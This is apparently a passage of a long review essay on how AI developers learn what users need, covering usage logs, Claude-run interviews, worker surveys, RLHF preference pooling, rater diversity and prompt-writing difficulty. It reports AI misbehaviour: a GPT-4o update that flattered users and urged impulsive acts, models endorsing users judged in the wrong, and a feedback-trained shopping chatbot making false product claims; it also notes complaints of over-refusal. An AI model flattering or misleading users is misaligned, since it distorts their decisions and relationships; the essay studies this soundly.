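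| Activity | Share of researchers' time | Share of sessions in chat and Cowork | Share of sessions in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideation and hypothesis generation | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Anthropic's session counts, if taken as a list of needs, would put data analysis far ahead and ideation near the bottom. Researchers spend little time on ideation, but they bring it to Claude even less often than that would suggest. The model's existing ability at a task does seem to predict use. Tasks in the top fifth of Anthropic's ratings of AI capability were about twice as common in chat and Cowork as researchers' time would suggest, and four times as common in Claude Code. A developer who used such counts to decide what to improve would keep improving the things its model already did well.

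The comparison is imperfect because most of the scientists surveyed were active AI users in the life and health sciences, and they were not necessarily the people whose use was logged. An activity can also be very important to research without anyone needing a model's help with it.

Anthropic suggests several reasons for the gap, and each would call for a different response from a designer. Gathering data often involves physical work, which a better chatbot would not do. Ideas may come up during sessions that the classifier labels as something else, in which case the need is already met and only the count is wrong. Some scientists may think current models are poor at generating ideas, which would be a reason to improve them. Others may prefer to have their own ideas and would have little use for the improvement.

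## What do people say they want when they are asked?

In a pilot study about a year earlier, Anthropic (2025) interviewed 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists. Of the scientists, 91% wanted more help from AI in their research, and many wanted a model that could suggest new hypotheses. But in 79% of their interviews, the main obstacle was that they did not trust the models enough. For these scientists at least, the small number of Claude sessions on ideas seems to reflect an unmet need more than a preference for working alone.

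People's accounts of how they use AI do not always match their usage records. In the pilot, 65% of participants described AI mainly as a collaborator and 35% as something that did tasks for them, but Anthropic's records showed an almost even split. Participants may have wanted to sound more involved than they were. Or their accounts may have been accurate because they reworked Claude's answers after closing the chat, which the records would not show.

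### Eighty thousand interviews in a week

The pilot tested Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that conducts interviews. The researchers set the goals, Claude drafts a list of questions, and the researchers revise it. According to Anthropic, Claude then holds a written conversation of 10 to 15 minutes with each participant in their own language. Afterwards it looks for themes and picks out quotations, which the researchers check and interpret. A questionnaire can reach as many people, but it can't follow up on an unexpected answer.

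Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, covers 80,508 people in 159 countries, who used 70 languages. Anthropic invited people with personal Claude accounts to take part during one week in December 2025.

One participant saved the whole conversation and published it as *anthropic research subject #80,508*. Claude first asked what the participant had last used a chatbot for, and then what they would want AI to help with in their life if they could wave a magic wand. Later it asked about a time when AI had felt like a step towards that vision, and whether AI might develop in ways contrary to it. Claude also wrote its own follow-ups between these fixed questions. For example, when the participant asked for help with research and planning, Claude asked what that would free them to do.

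To analyse the interviews, Anthropic had Claude assign each person one main hope. About 1% expressed none.

| Main hope | What people wanted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Professional excellence | To hand over routine tasks and do better work | 18.8% |
| Personal transformation | To grow, feel better or change their habits | 13.7% |
| Life management | Help with schedules, organisation and mental load | 13.5% |
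| Time freedom | More time for family, friends, hobbies and rest | 11.1% |
| Financial independence | Income or economic security | 9.7% |
| Societal transformation | Progress on problems such as disease and poverty | 9.4% |
| Entrepreneurship | To start or expand a business | 8.7% |
| Learning and growth | A personal teacher | 8.4% |
| Creative expression | To make art, games, music, films or books | 5.6% |

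These averages come from a very uneven sample. North America and Western Europe supplied nearly half the interviews, while Sub-Saharan Africa supplied about 2,000. People in Africa, Latin America and much of Asia were more likely to want help with starting a business, often because they had no other access to funding or staff. Learning was the main hope of 14% of people in Central Asia and 13% in South Asia. North Americans were especially keen on life management. A developer who relied on the global figures would mostly be following the wishes of people in rich countries.

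### From productivity to family

Many people started by talking about productivity but gave a different reason when Claude asked what they hoped it would make possible. A wish to automate emails, for instance, turned out to be a wish for more time with family. An office worker in Colombia said that being more efficient had let them cook with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. Friedman and colleagues also recommended asking why, and here too the answer changes what a designer should do. Someone who wants faster email so they can get home earlier, rather than send more of it, also needs their employer not to fill the time they save.

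Half of the interviewees mentioned saving time as a benefit, but 18% said the savings could be illusory, because they had to check the model's work or because people now expected more of them. Nearly all of those 18% were speaking from experience.

Follow-up questions can also suggest answers. Asking people what productivity would free them to do implies that they want it for the sake of something else. In *Interview with Claude* (2025), another transcript that a participant made public, Claude proposed that "the deeper goal is to free up mental bandwidth" and asked whether that sounded right. A participant can easily say yes to such a question, and anyone coding the transcript could then record Claude's suggestion as the participant's hope. We can't tell from two transcripts how often this happened. The follow-ups clearly did not lead everyone to the same answer, since more people were placed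 in the category for better work than in the one for free time.

Claude also seems to have asked a leading question about progress. Anthropic reports that 81% of people said yes when asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards their vision. In both published transcripts, however, Claude asked the participant to describe a time when AI had done so, which assumes that there was one. A single step was also enough for a yes, so a person who hopes for financial independence could truthfully say yes after getting help with one invoice. The most common kind of progress was in productivity (32%), followed by having a partner to think with (17%).

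The other 19% said that AI had not delivered. One person in Germany thought it should clean windows and empty the dishwasher so that people could paint and write poetry, a wish that would not appear in any usage log.

### What Claude users worried about

People could raise any number of concerns, and they raised 2.3 on average. The most common was unreliability (27%), followed by jobs and the economy (22%), the loss of human autonomy (22%) and the decline of people's ability to think for themselves (16%). About 11% had no concerns.

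Some of these complaints call for opposite changes. Almost 12% complained that models were too restricted, for example in refusing legitimate requests, while 11% worried that models were too agreeable and encouraged people's delusions. A developer can't satisfy both groups by making the model stricter or more relaxed overall, and would need to know which requests each group had in mind.

Anthropic also separated concerns based on personal experience from concerns about the future. Of the people who said that unreliability led to bad decisions, 79% had experienced this themselves, compared with 46% of those who worried about losing the ability to think. For a designer, the first group's complaints are closer to test results, while the second group's worry is partly a forecast, though it may also be right.

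Some people both valued and feared the same thing. Those who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to worry about becoming dependent on it. Anthropic admits that the order of the questions may have had some influence. Claude asked for a positive vision first and then for anything that would go against it, which invites people to name the bad side of what they have just praised. Anthropic replies that this should have affected every topic about equally, whereas the link between benefit and harm was much stronger for some topics than for others. That is a reasonable defence of the link, but we still don't know how many concerns people would have raised, or how hopeful they would have sounded, if Claude had begun with the concerns.

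### Claude as interviewer and coder

Participants knew that an AI was asking them about AI. In its report on the pilot, Anthropic acknowledges that this could have changed what they were willing to say, and that an interviewer that reads only text will miss tone of voice. Participants liked the interviews, and 97% felt that the conversation had captured their thoughts well. But they may still have left out things they didn't want to tell the company that makes the product.

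The coding is harder for an outsider to judge. When Claude coded people's answers to the question about concerns, it found concerns about unreliability in 27% of interviews. When it searched whole interviews for people who said unreliability got in the way of good decisions, the figure was 37%. Both figures may be accurate, but they give different impressions of how big the problem is.

Inferring things that nobody asked about is riskier still. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), Claude rated each person's productivity gain or loss on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.1, or "substantially more productive". But the interviewer had not asked directly about productivity, and 42% of people gave no clear indication of it. The scale is also lopsided, with one point for a loss, one for no change and five for gains. A blog post, flyingpenguin's *Anthropic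 Says Claude Scores Itself Best Claude*, objects that Claude was in effect grading its own interviews, and that only Anthropic had reviewed the process. Anthropic says that structured surveys should confirm the findings.

The people who agreed to talk were already favourable towards Claude. They were active users who had found it useful enough to keep using. The invitation did not go to business accounts, so it left out people whose employers required them to use Claude, unless they also had a personal account.

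Anthropic has a commercial interest in hearing that its customers are hopeful, and it chose the questions, the categories and the quotations. But it also published plenty of unflattering material, including complaints about its own model, and released the pilot transcripts so that other researchers could reach their own conclusions. Having an independent team recode a sample by hand would remove much of the doubt about Claude's coding, but it wouldn't address concerns about who took part.

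### Asking people who may not use AI

Anthropic (2026) tried to reach the wider public in its Public Record survey, for which the polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from its online panel in November and December 2025. The answers were weighted to match the population by state, age, gender, education and ethnicity, so if young men, for example, made up too small a part of the sample, each of their answers counted for a little more. Weighting can't correct for every difference between people who join online panels and people who don't, but the sample is far closer to the public than a sample of Claude users is.

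Respondents chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Curing diseases came first (48%), followed by helping people with disabilities (36%). Technological progress and making life easier tied for third (23% each). Therapy and relief from loneliness ranked lowest.

The contrast with the Claude users is less sharp than it looks. Their second most common hope was personal transformation, but most of that category is not about therapy or loneliness. Only 21% of the people in it wanted support with their mental health and 5% wanted a romantic relationship with AI, or roughly 3% and under 1% of all interviewees. Many of the others wanted help with their physical health or a partner to think with.

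The two studies also asked different questions. Claude asked participants what AI could do for them, so they mostly talked about their own lives. The survey asked people for their top three hopes for AI in general, so someone who wanted a chatbot to talk to on bad nights might still have left out therapy in favour of something like a cure for cancer. The survey shows that Americans don't consider therapy a priority for AI, but it doesn't show how many would use it.

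The figures on job losses give some idea of how much the sample and the format each matter. Among Americans who never use AI, 70% were worried about job losses, compared with 54% of those who use it at work every day. Both groups saw the same list of possible harms, so the difference must come from the people, though not necessarily from their use of AI. In the interviews, only about 25% of North American Claude users brought up jobs and the economy. They were AI users too, so much of the gap between 25% and 54% probably comes from the format. A list reminds people of worries they would not have mentioned, and the survey counted anyone who was even "somewhat worried".

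The survey also asked people how well AI could do 14 kinds of work task and how much they wanted AI involved in each one in their own job. Three-quarters thought AI was at least as good as humans at research. Yet even for the tasks they rated AI best at, such as research and data analysis, nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work. People were more willing to accept AI where they thought it more capable, so better models might persuade some of those who wanted none. Others may enjoy the task, fear for their job or think the work is theirs to do, and better models would give them no reason to change their minds.

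A large part of the American public might be better served by a product that lets them do without AI. A developer who relied on the interviews with Claude users might instead conclude that people want AI to take over routine work and only need it to be more reliable.

### Linking answers to use

In April 2026 Anthropic launched another survey, the Economic Index Survey. For about 9,700 respondents, Anthropic linked the answers to a sample of up to 20 of the same person's Claude sessions to compare their answers with their actual use. This avoids a problem with the pilot, which compared one group's descriptions with another group's records, so any difference might have come from differences between the groups.

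In the last question, people were asked to "dream big" about an economy shaped by AI in ten years. More than half hoped for meaningful work in which people collaborate with AI, and just over half hoped that AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs. About a third wanted the economic gains to be widely shared. An answer could fall under several themes, and many people evidently wanted both meaningful work and less tedious work.

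Respondents who handed whole tasks to Claude more often were more optimistic about what AI would do for their pay, job security and sense of meaning over the next year. They were also about as likely as everyone else to say they were learning more with AI. But enthusiasts may delegate more, and people can lose a skill without noticing, so these answers don't show that delegating is harmless.

The sample was even less typical of the public than its focus on Claude users would suggest. Only 12% of the linked respondents were women, and about 30% worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers. Anthropic also excluded people with fewer than five sessions during the study period, so the sample leaves out anyone who tried Claude once or twice and then stopped.

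### What workers want to hand over

"Help with routine work" is too vague to guide a design. Between January and May 2025, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked American workers about specific tasks for *Future of Work with AI Agents*. Their database, WORKBank, covers 1,500 people in 104 occupations and 844 tasks that can be done on a computer, taken from a US government list of what each occupation does. They recruited people through LinkedIn and two online platforms for paid work and research.

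Shao and colleagues asked participants to describe their work aloud and then rate only tasks they had done themselves. For each task, participants first said how worried they would be about losing their job if AI could do it, and how much they enjoyed it. They then said how much they wanted AI to do it for them, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). Anthropic's interviewer started with hopes, whereas Shao and colleagues raised the drawbacks first, which may have made people more cautious.

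Even so, the average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the tasks. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. Tax preparers were keenest to give up scheduling appointments, and payroll clerks wanted help correcting past pay errors. Editors did not want AI to write articles for them. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks scored above 3.

Shao and colleagues also asked 52 AI specialists how well current systems could do each task. They combined the two sets of ratings to sort the tasks into four zones.

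| | Specialists thought AI was capable | Specialists thought AI was not yet capable |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers wanted automation** | "Green light" | "R&D opportunity" |
| **Workers did not want it** | "Red light" | "Low priority" |

Stanford University (2025) classed tasks such as monitoring budgets and creating production schedules as R&D opportunities. Ratings of what workers wanted correlated only weakly with ratings of what AI could do (0.17).

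To see where investment was going, the researchers used a language model to match AI companies backed by Y Combinator, an American investor in start-ups, with the tasks they served. Of the matches, 41% were in the two zones where workers did not want automation. The researchers call this a critical mismatch, but the other 59% were in the zones where workers did want it. This fairly even spread suggests that investors were paying little attention to workers' wishes rather than going against them. A count of companies also does not measure how much money each one received.

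The zones are also less precise than they look. Workers disagreed so much that only about 5% of the variation in ratings came from differences between tasks. Shao and colleagues regard this as a real signal, and it probably is across hundreds of tasks, but it is very weak for a single task. By their estimates, tasks typically differ by about a quarter of a point, but with roughly eight ratings per task, chance alone would typically shift a task's average by about 0.4 points. Many tasks could therefore have landed in a different zone if other people had answered. A company that wanted to automate a task such as budget monitoring would be wise to survey more of the people who do it.

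The researchers also report that for 47.5% of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the specialists thought necessary. The project website, Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents*, warns that this may cause friction as AI improves. But the researchers asked workers how much collaboration would be "needed" to complete the task effectively, not how much they would like. Some workers may have meant that they wanted to stay involved, while others may have known about a difficulty in the task that the specialists had overlooked. A designer should respond differently to these two reasons.

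Researchers have begun to use these stated wishes as a target for AI development. In *JobBench*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a test of 130 tasks from duties that WORKBank's participants wanted to hand over. One task involves comparing several sources, the kind of fact-checking that reporters would like to delegate. The best system they tried, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, scored 45.9% on the harder half of the test. Newer models would probably do better. However, Li and colleagues chose occupations by total wages as well as by what workers wanted, so the test may never include a duty that people in a small or badly paid occupation are desperate to hand over.

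## Do ratings and choices reveal what users need?

WORKBank's participants had to rate their wishes numerically, and Claude's interviewees had to describe theirs. Raters who provide preference data only have to pick the better of two answers, without explaining the choice or even knowing the reason for it. Their choices also usually affect a model's behaviour much more directly than survey answers do, because developers use them in post-training.

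### How choices become a training target

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained an existing model, GPT-3, to imitate them. For about 33,000 requests, contractors then ranked several of the model's answers from best to worst. The researchers used these rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to score any answer by predicting how much the contractors would like it. Finally, they had the language model answer another 31,000 requests, used the reward model instead of contractors to score the answers, and repeatedly adjusted the language model towards answers with higher scores.

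It worked well by the contractors' own standards. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. Even when the InstructGPT model was less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size, they preferred its answers.

To turn choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the chance that one option beats another. If answers A and B have scores rA and rB, the chance that a rater picks A is:

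exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB))

Here exp is the exponential function. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most likely.

A developer who uses this formula assumes that all raters share one set of scores. The formula treats disagreement between raters as random error, which is more common when the answers are close in quality. This is reasonable when some raters miss an arithmetic mistake in one answer, but less so when half the raters want a condolence message to mention God and the other half don't. The formula would give the versions with and without the mention equal scores, just as it would if no rater had a preference.

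### What happens when raters disagree

Suppose people ask a chatbot why a tablet might cause dizziness, and it can give three answers. A is one sentence, B is a paragraph and C is a full page. 60% of raters like short answers and rank A over B over C. The other 40% want some detail and rank B over C over A. The developer pools everyone's choices across all three pairs.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
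|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (sentence) | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B (paragraph) | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C (page) | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

B wins, although most people like A best. If we fit the Bradley–Terry formula to these results and set C's score to 0, A gets about 1.24 and B about 1.55. These scores imply that A would beat B only 42% of the time, but A actually does so 60% of the time, because a single set of scores cannot describe two groups that want different things.

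If the developer removes C, A beats B by 60 to 40. Including C changed the winner, even though C was nobody's favourite.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that, with enough data and every pair equally likely to come up, pooled preference learning always ranks answers in the same order as a Borda count. In this voting rule, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. With 100 raters, B would get 140 points, A 120 and C 40, which are the totals in the table multiplied by 100.

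A company that needs a single default might reasonably choose B, because nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% of raters rank A last. But the developer may not realise that there has been a vote, and the result depends on which answers happened to be included.

The choices also don't show how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users get a slightly more relevant answer, but poorer students may not find out about aid that could help them afford college.

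Siththaranjan and colleagues call a rater's income "hidden context" because it influences the rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model. They propose estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, so that developers can use a wide range as a sign of disagreement. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged answers on helpfulness and others on harmlessness, and the method detected the conflict between the two aims. It doesn't resolve such conflicts, so the developer would still have to decide how the model should handle the Pell Grant.

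### Who the raters have been

InstructGPT's raters were 40 contractors. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), 53% were from South-East Asia and 17% from the United States, three-quarters were under 35, and 90% had a degree. OpenAI had screened them, partly for how closely their judgements matched the researchers' own. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not with "human values" in general. OpenAI published no such details about GPT-4's raters.

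Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, studied how much the choice of raters matters. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through a website for paid research. Participants first completed a survey about themselves and how they thought a model should behave. The researchers then asked each person to have six conversations with models: two about anything, two about something important to them and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations.

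The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, and the small model Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this may be because people in different places asked about different things. But participants disagreed about the answers even when they had asked almost the same question, such as whether God exists.

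Kirk and colleagues also simulated panels of raters choosing one model for everybody. Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that the population liked less. All-male panels tended to make worse choices for everyone else. Panels of 100 white participants chose well for the population as a whole, but left non-white participants worse off than representative panels did. A developer looking only at the average would have missed this difference.

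No panel could have picked a model that pleased everyone. When the most popular model in the American sample appeared alongside three others, participants chose it 45% of the time. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but they still preferred another model more than half the time.

All 21 models are now long out of date, though people probably still disagree. PRISM's participants all spoke English, and they were still disproportionately white, Western and educated. Researchers at Meta have since built a larger dataset, Community Alignment, with raters from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares it with PRISM and with a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022.

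| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Share not in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 115 | 169,352 | 0% |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 1% |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 66% |

In the two older datasets, only one person judged each prompt. In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single request instead of inferring it from similar ones.

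Recruiting more varied raters does not help much if the answers they choose from are all alike. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model only produces secular answers, raters cannot express a preference for one that draws on faith. Similarly, the presenter with the clock and the cards could not choose a watch that buzzes because nobody had offered her one.

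To find out how common this is, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries. For each everyday request, participants chose between a model's ordinary answer and three answers selected to reflect different values, such as traditional and secular ones. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models. In English, the models leaned almost without exception towards secular values and self-expression, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences. This figure may understate how well ordinary answers suit people, because the main analysis leaves out every case in which a participant chose the model's ordinary answer. Still, when the researchers took four answers from the same model, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model to write four answers that reflected diverse values raised this to 60%.

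### Liking an answer and benefiting from it

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

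OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can sometimes favor more agreeable answers.

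OpenAI's tests before the launch did not prevent it. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. The company trusted the users' response over the testers' doubts, and later said this was "the wrong call". It has since promised to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when the user figures look good.

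OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, so nobody can tell from this episode how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The episode does show that a model can pass a test of whether users like it even when its developer thinks it is bad for them.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how flattery affects people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average.

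The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being one of the people the forum had judged in the wrong, and read an AI-written answer that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot for eight turns. Everyone rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows the sycophantic group's ratings relative to the critical group's.

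| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral style | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, answer labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers 9–15% higher for quality, so training a model on their ratings would teach it to flatter. After the live chat, they were also 13% more inclined to return to the sycophantic chatbot with similar questions. Participants trusted an answer less when told it came from an AI, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

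The experiments have limits. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, so they can't say how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. They mostly measured intentions, although people who had read a critical answer were also more likely to apologise or admit fault in a letter to the other person (75% against 50%). In the live chats, the researchers had only one side's account of the conflict. Some participants may have been right, in which case a chatbot that persuaded them to apologise would not have helped them.

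*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), an article in Korean, reports a smaller experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart. The 438 participants each discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them or a popular model with its default settings. People liked the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, and wrote longer and more developed replies. The default chatbot had much the same effect as the validating one on people's enjoyment and on how much thought they put in.

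Hall and Hart's participants reported their own impressions of how much they had learned, but their answers suggest that the wording of the question matters. Asking "Which did you enjoy?" would lead a developer to favour the validating chatbot, and asking "Which taught you more?" the challenging one.

### Are choices harder to fake than survey answers?

A defender of preference data could reply that people's choices at least show what they like more accurately than their survey answers do. Anyone can tell a researcher that they value frank criticism, because saying so is easy and sounds admirable. A rater who has to choose between a frank answer and a flattering one may reveal a preference they would never admit to.

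Kirk and colleagues' results give this some support. In the survey, most participants agreed strongly that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful. But the qualities they said were important correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing one model's answer over another's. That could mean participants answered the survey partly to make a good impression. The researchers suggest other explanations, such as the particular conversations, the models available or the design of the task. For example, someone who cares about accuracy can't use it to choose between four accurate answers.

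Choices are also fairly easy to fake. A paid rater does not have to rely on the answer they pick, so a careless or dishonest choice has no more consequence for them than a false survey answer would. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can even have a reason to lie. In the dizziness example, the 60% who like the single sentence could pretend to prefer the full page to the paragraph. The paragraph's total would then fall from 1.4 to 0.8 and the page's would rise to 1.0, so the sentence would win with 1.2. Contractors have little reason to do this, but an organised group of users could if a company trained its model on their feedback.

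Ratings and choices can accurately record what people wanted at that moment without being evidence of what they needed. This is probably a bigger problem than dishonesty. Cheng and colleagues' participants had no obvious reason to pretend that they liked being flattered, so their ratings were probably sincere, but they would still have been a poor guide for anyone trying to help the participants get on with the other person. Kirk and colleagues make a similar point about participants who wanted models to seem more human, despite evidence that this can be harmful.

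### Asking again later

If people rate an answer before they know how it turned out, one solution is to ask them again later. OpenAI moved in this direction after withdrawing the GPT-4o update. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested the idea with chatbots that advise shoppers. They trained one version of a small model on feedback given straight after the conversation, and another on feedback given after a simulation of what happened next. For example, the customer might find out that the television they bought lacked the resolution they wanted. In both cases, a larger language model played the customer and gave the feedback.

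The reasoning behind the second version is that a chatbot can earn a good immediate rating by raising false hopes, for example by claiming that a television has a feature it lacks. Once the customer knows what the television can do, the false claim no longer improves the rating, so training does not encourage it.

The researchers then recruited 200 real people and gave each a requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution. Participants questioned one of the chatbots about three products, decided whether to buy one and rated the service out of 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could keep the product or return it.

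| Training feedback | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Share who regretted their decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first ratings would have thought the two chatbots equally good, but the second ratings showed that one was misleading its customers. A language model supplied all the training feedback, so the experiment shows how immediate ratings can affect a model but doesn't establish whether they have affected commercial models this way.

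Shopping is an unusually easy case. The requirement was explicit, the product either met it or didn't, and the researchers could reveal the result within minutes. Someone who asks a chatbot how to deal with a brother after a quarrel may be satisfied when it tells them they were right. They may not know for months whether the advice was good, and if they don't apologise, they will never know what would have happened if they had. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair", and they would not necessarily answer differently if asked again a month later.

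## Why is it hard for users to say what they need from a language model?

A user has to ask for something before there is an answer to rate. If the daughter pastes in her father's clinical note and types "Can you explain this?", she leaves out most of what matters: whether she wants to know which tablets have changed, whether she will read the explanation aloud to him, and how much she already understands. She may not have thought about these things yet. Designers described such problems decades before ChatGPT, but language models have changed where these problems arise.

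### Three gulfs

In 1988 the psychologist Donald Norman described two gulfs between people and machines, which Ziems and colleagues count among the foundations of interface design. The gulf of execution is the gap between wanting to do something and knowing how to get the machine to do it. A clerk faces this gulf when she wants to move an appointment to Thursday but can't find the right menu. The gulf of evaluation is the gap between what the machine shows and what the person understands from it. If the clerk presses "save" and the screen goes blank, she can't tell whether the appointment has moved.

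Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* that language models narrow the gulf of execution, because users can just type what they want, but may widen the gulf of evaluation, because the same words can produce a different result each time. The paper adds a third gulf, the gulf of envisioning, between a person's first vague intention and a prompt (the text a user gives a model) that anticipates what the model could do with it. With most software, people don't have to cross this gulf, because a designer foresaw their intention and made a control for it, such as the "bold" button.

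Their example is a toast for a friend's retirement. The prompt "Write a toast for Taylor" will probably produce something generic. A better one might ask for five heartwarming minutes with a humorous twist and good wishes for the golf course, but the user has to think of all that first. Three things can go wrong:

- **The capability gap.** The user doesn't know how to turn the goal into a task the model can do. Cutting two pages to one, for example, involves many decisions about what to keep, which people normally make as they write.
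- **The instruction gap.** The user knows what the task is but can't put it into words that produce the right result. A small change of wording can change the output a lot.
- **The intentionality gap.** The user doesn't know what a good result would look like. Someone who hasn't planned the toast has nothing to compare the draft with.

Subramonyam and colleagues accept that users can often get what they need by looking at a draft and asking for changes, but reading and correcting drafts takes time, and people tend to become attached to the first solution they see. Taylor's friend might keep revising a mediocre toast without considering a quite different one. The argument is mostly theoretical and relies on older research into how people write and solve problems. In one study they cite, artists who rearranged the objects and tried different angles while making a still life produced more original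 drawings. This fits the argument, although better artists may simply explore more.

Designers have a similar problem. In *Re-examining Whether, Why, and How Human-AI Interaction Is Uniquely Difficult to Design*, Yang, Steinfeld and colleagues (2020) traced the difficulty of designing with AI to uncertainty about what a system can do and to the complexity of its output, which is hard to show in a mock-up. So when designers ask users what they want from a chatbot, neither group is sure what is possible.

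### Watching people write prompts

For *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched ten people try to build a tutorial chatbot on GPT-3 using only written instructions. Four were professional programmers, three were amateur programmers and three had little or no programming experience, according to AI2050's *Community Perspective* interview with co-author Qian Yang. Participants tried ideas as they occurred to them but struggled to make systematic progress. One risk was that a prompt would work for some inputs and fail for others, so a chatbot that passes its first few tests may look finished when it isn't.

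Participants also wrote to the model as they would to a person. GPT-3 was more likely to be brief if the prompt included the instruction to be succinct three times. But people were reluctant to repeat themselves because it felt impolite, even after the researchers had explained that repetition helped.

*Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) describes similar trouble among people who asked an assistant for help with unfamiliar software. Some thought it worked like a search engine. One typed keywords from the task and needed several rounds of clarification to get a relevant response. Only two of the 16 participants got what they wanted by breaking the task into steps. Participants called the prompt-writing guidelines unnecessary because it was quicker to type something and see what came back. That approach is sensible for software menus, where a wrong answer soon becomes obvious,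 but it would be a poor one for questions about the father's tablets.

### Has the gap narrowed?

These experiments used models that are long out of date, and some of the findings were specific to those models. For example, few people today would need to ask three times for a short answer.

Recent reviews still describe prompting as difficult. *How to Ask the AI* (2026) calls it a skilled process that can challenge even experienced users, and notes that slight rephrasing may still change the output. Ziems and colleagues write that both of Yang's problems remain even though models have improved. But their evidence that users consistently struggle to write prompts is the GPT-3 study of 2023. A better test would give similar people the same task with an old model and a new one, but neither review does this.

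The instruction gap should shrink as models get better at interpreting loose wording. The capability gap may have grown, because models' abilities change so quickly that what a user learned about their limits last year may no longer be true. Better models probably help least with the intentionality gap. If Taylor's friend hasn't decided whether the toast should make people laugh or cry, no model can infer that decision from the prompt.

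### Letting people try a working model

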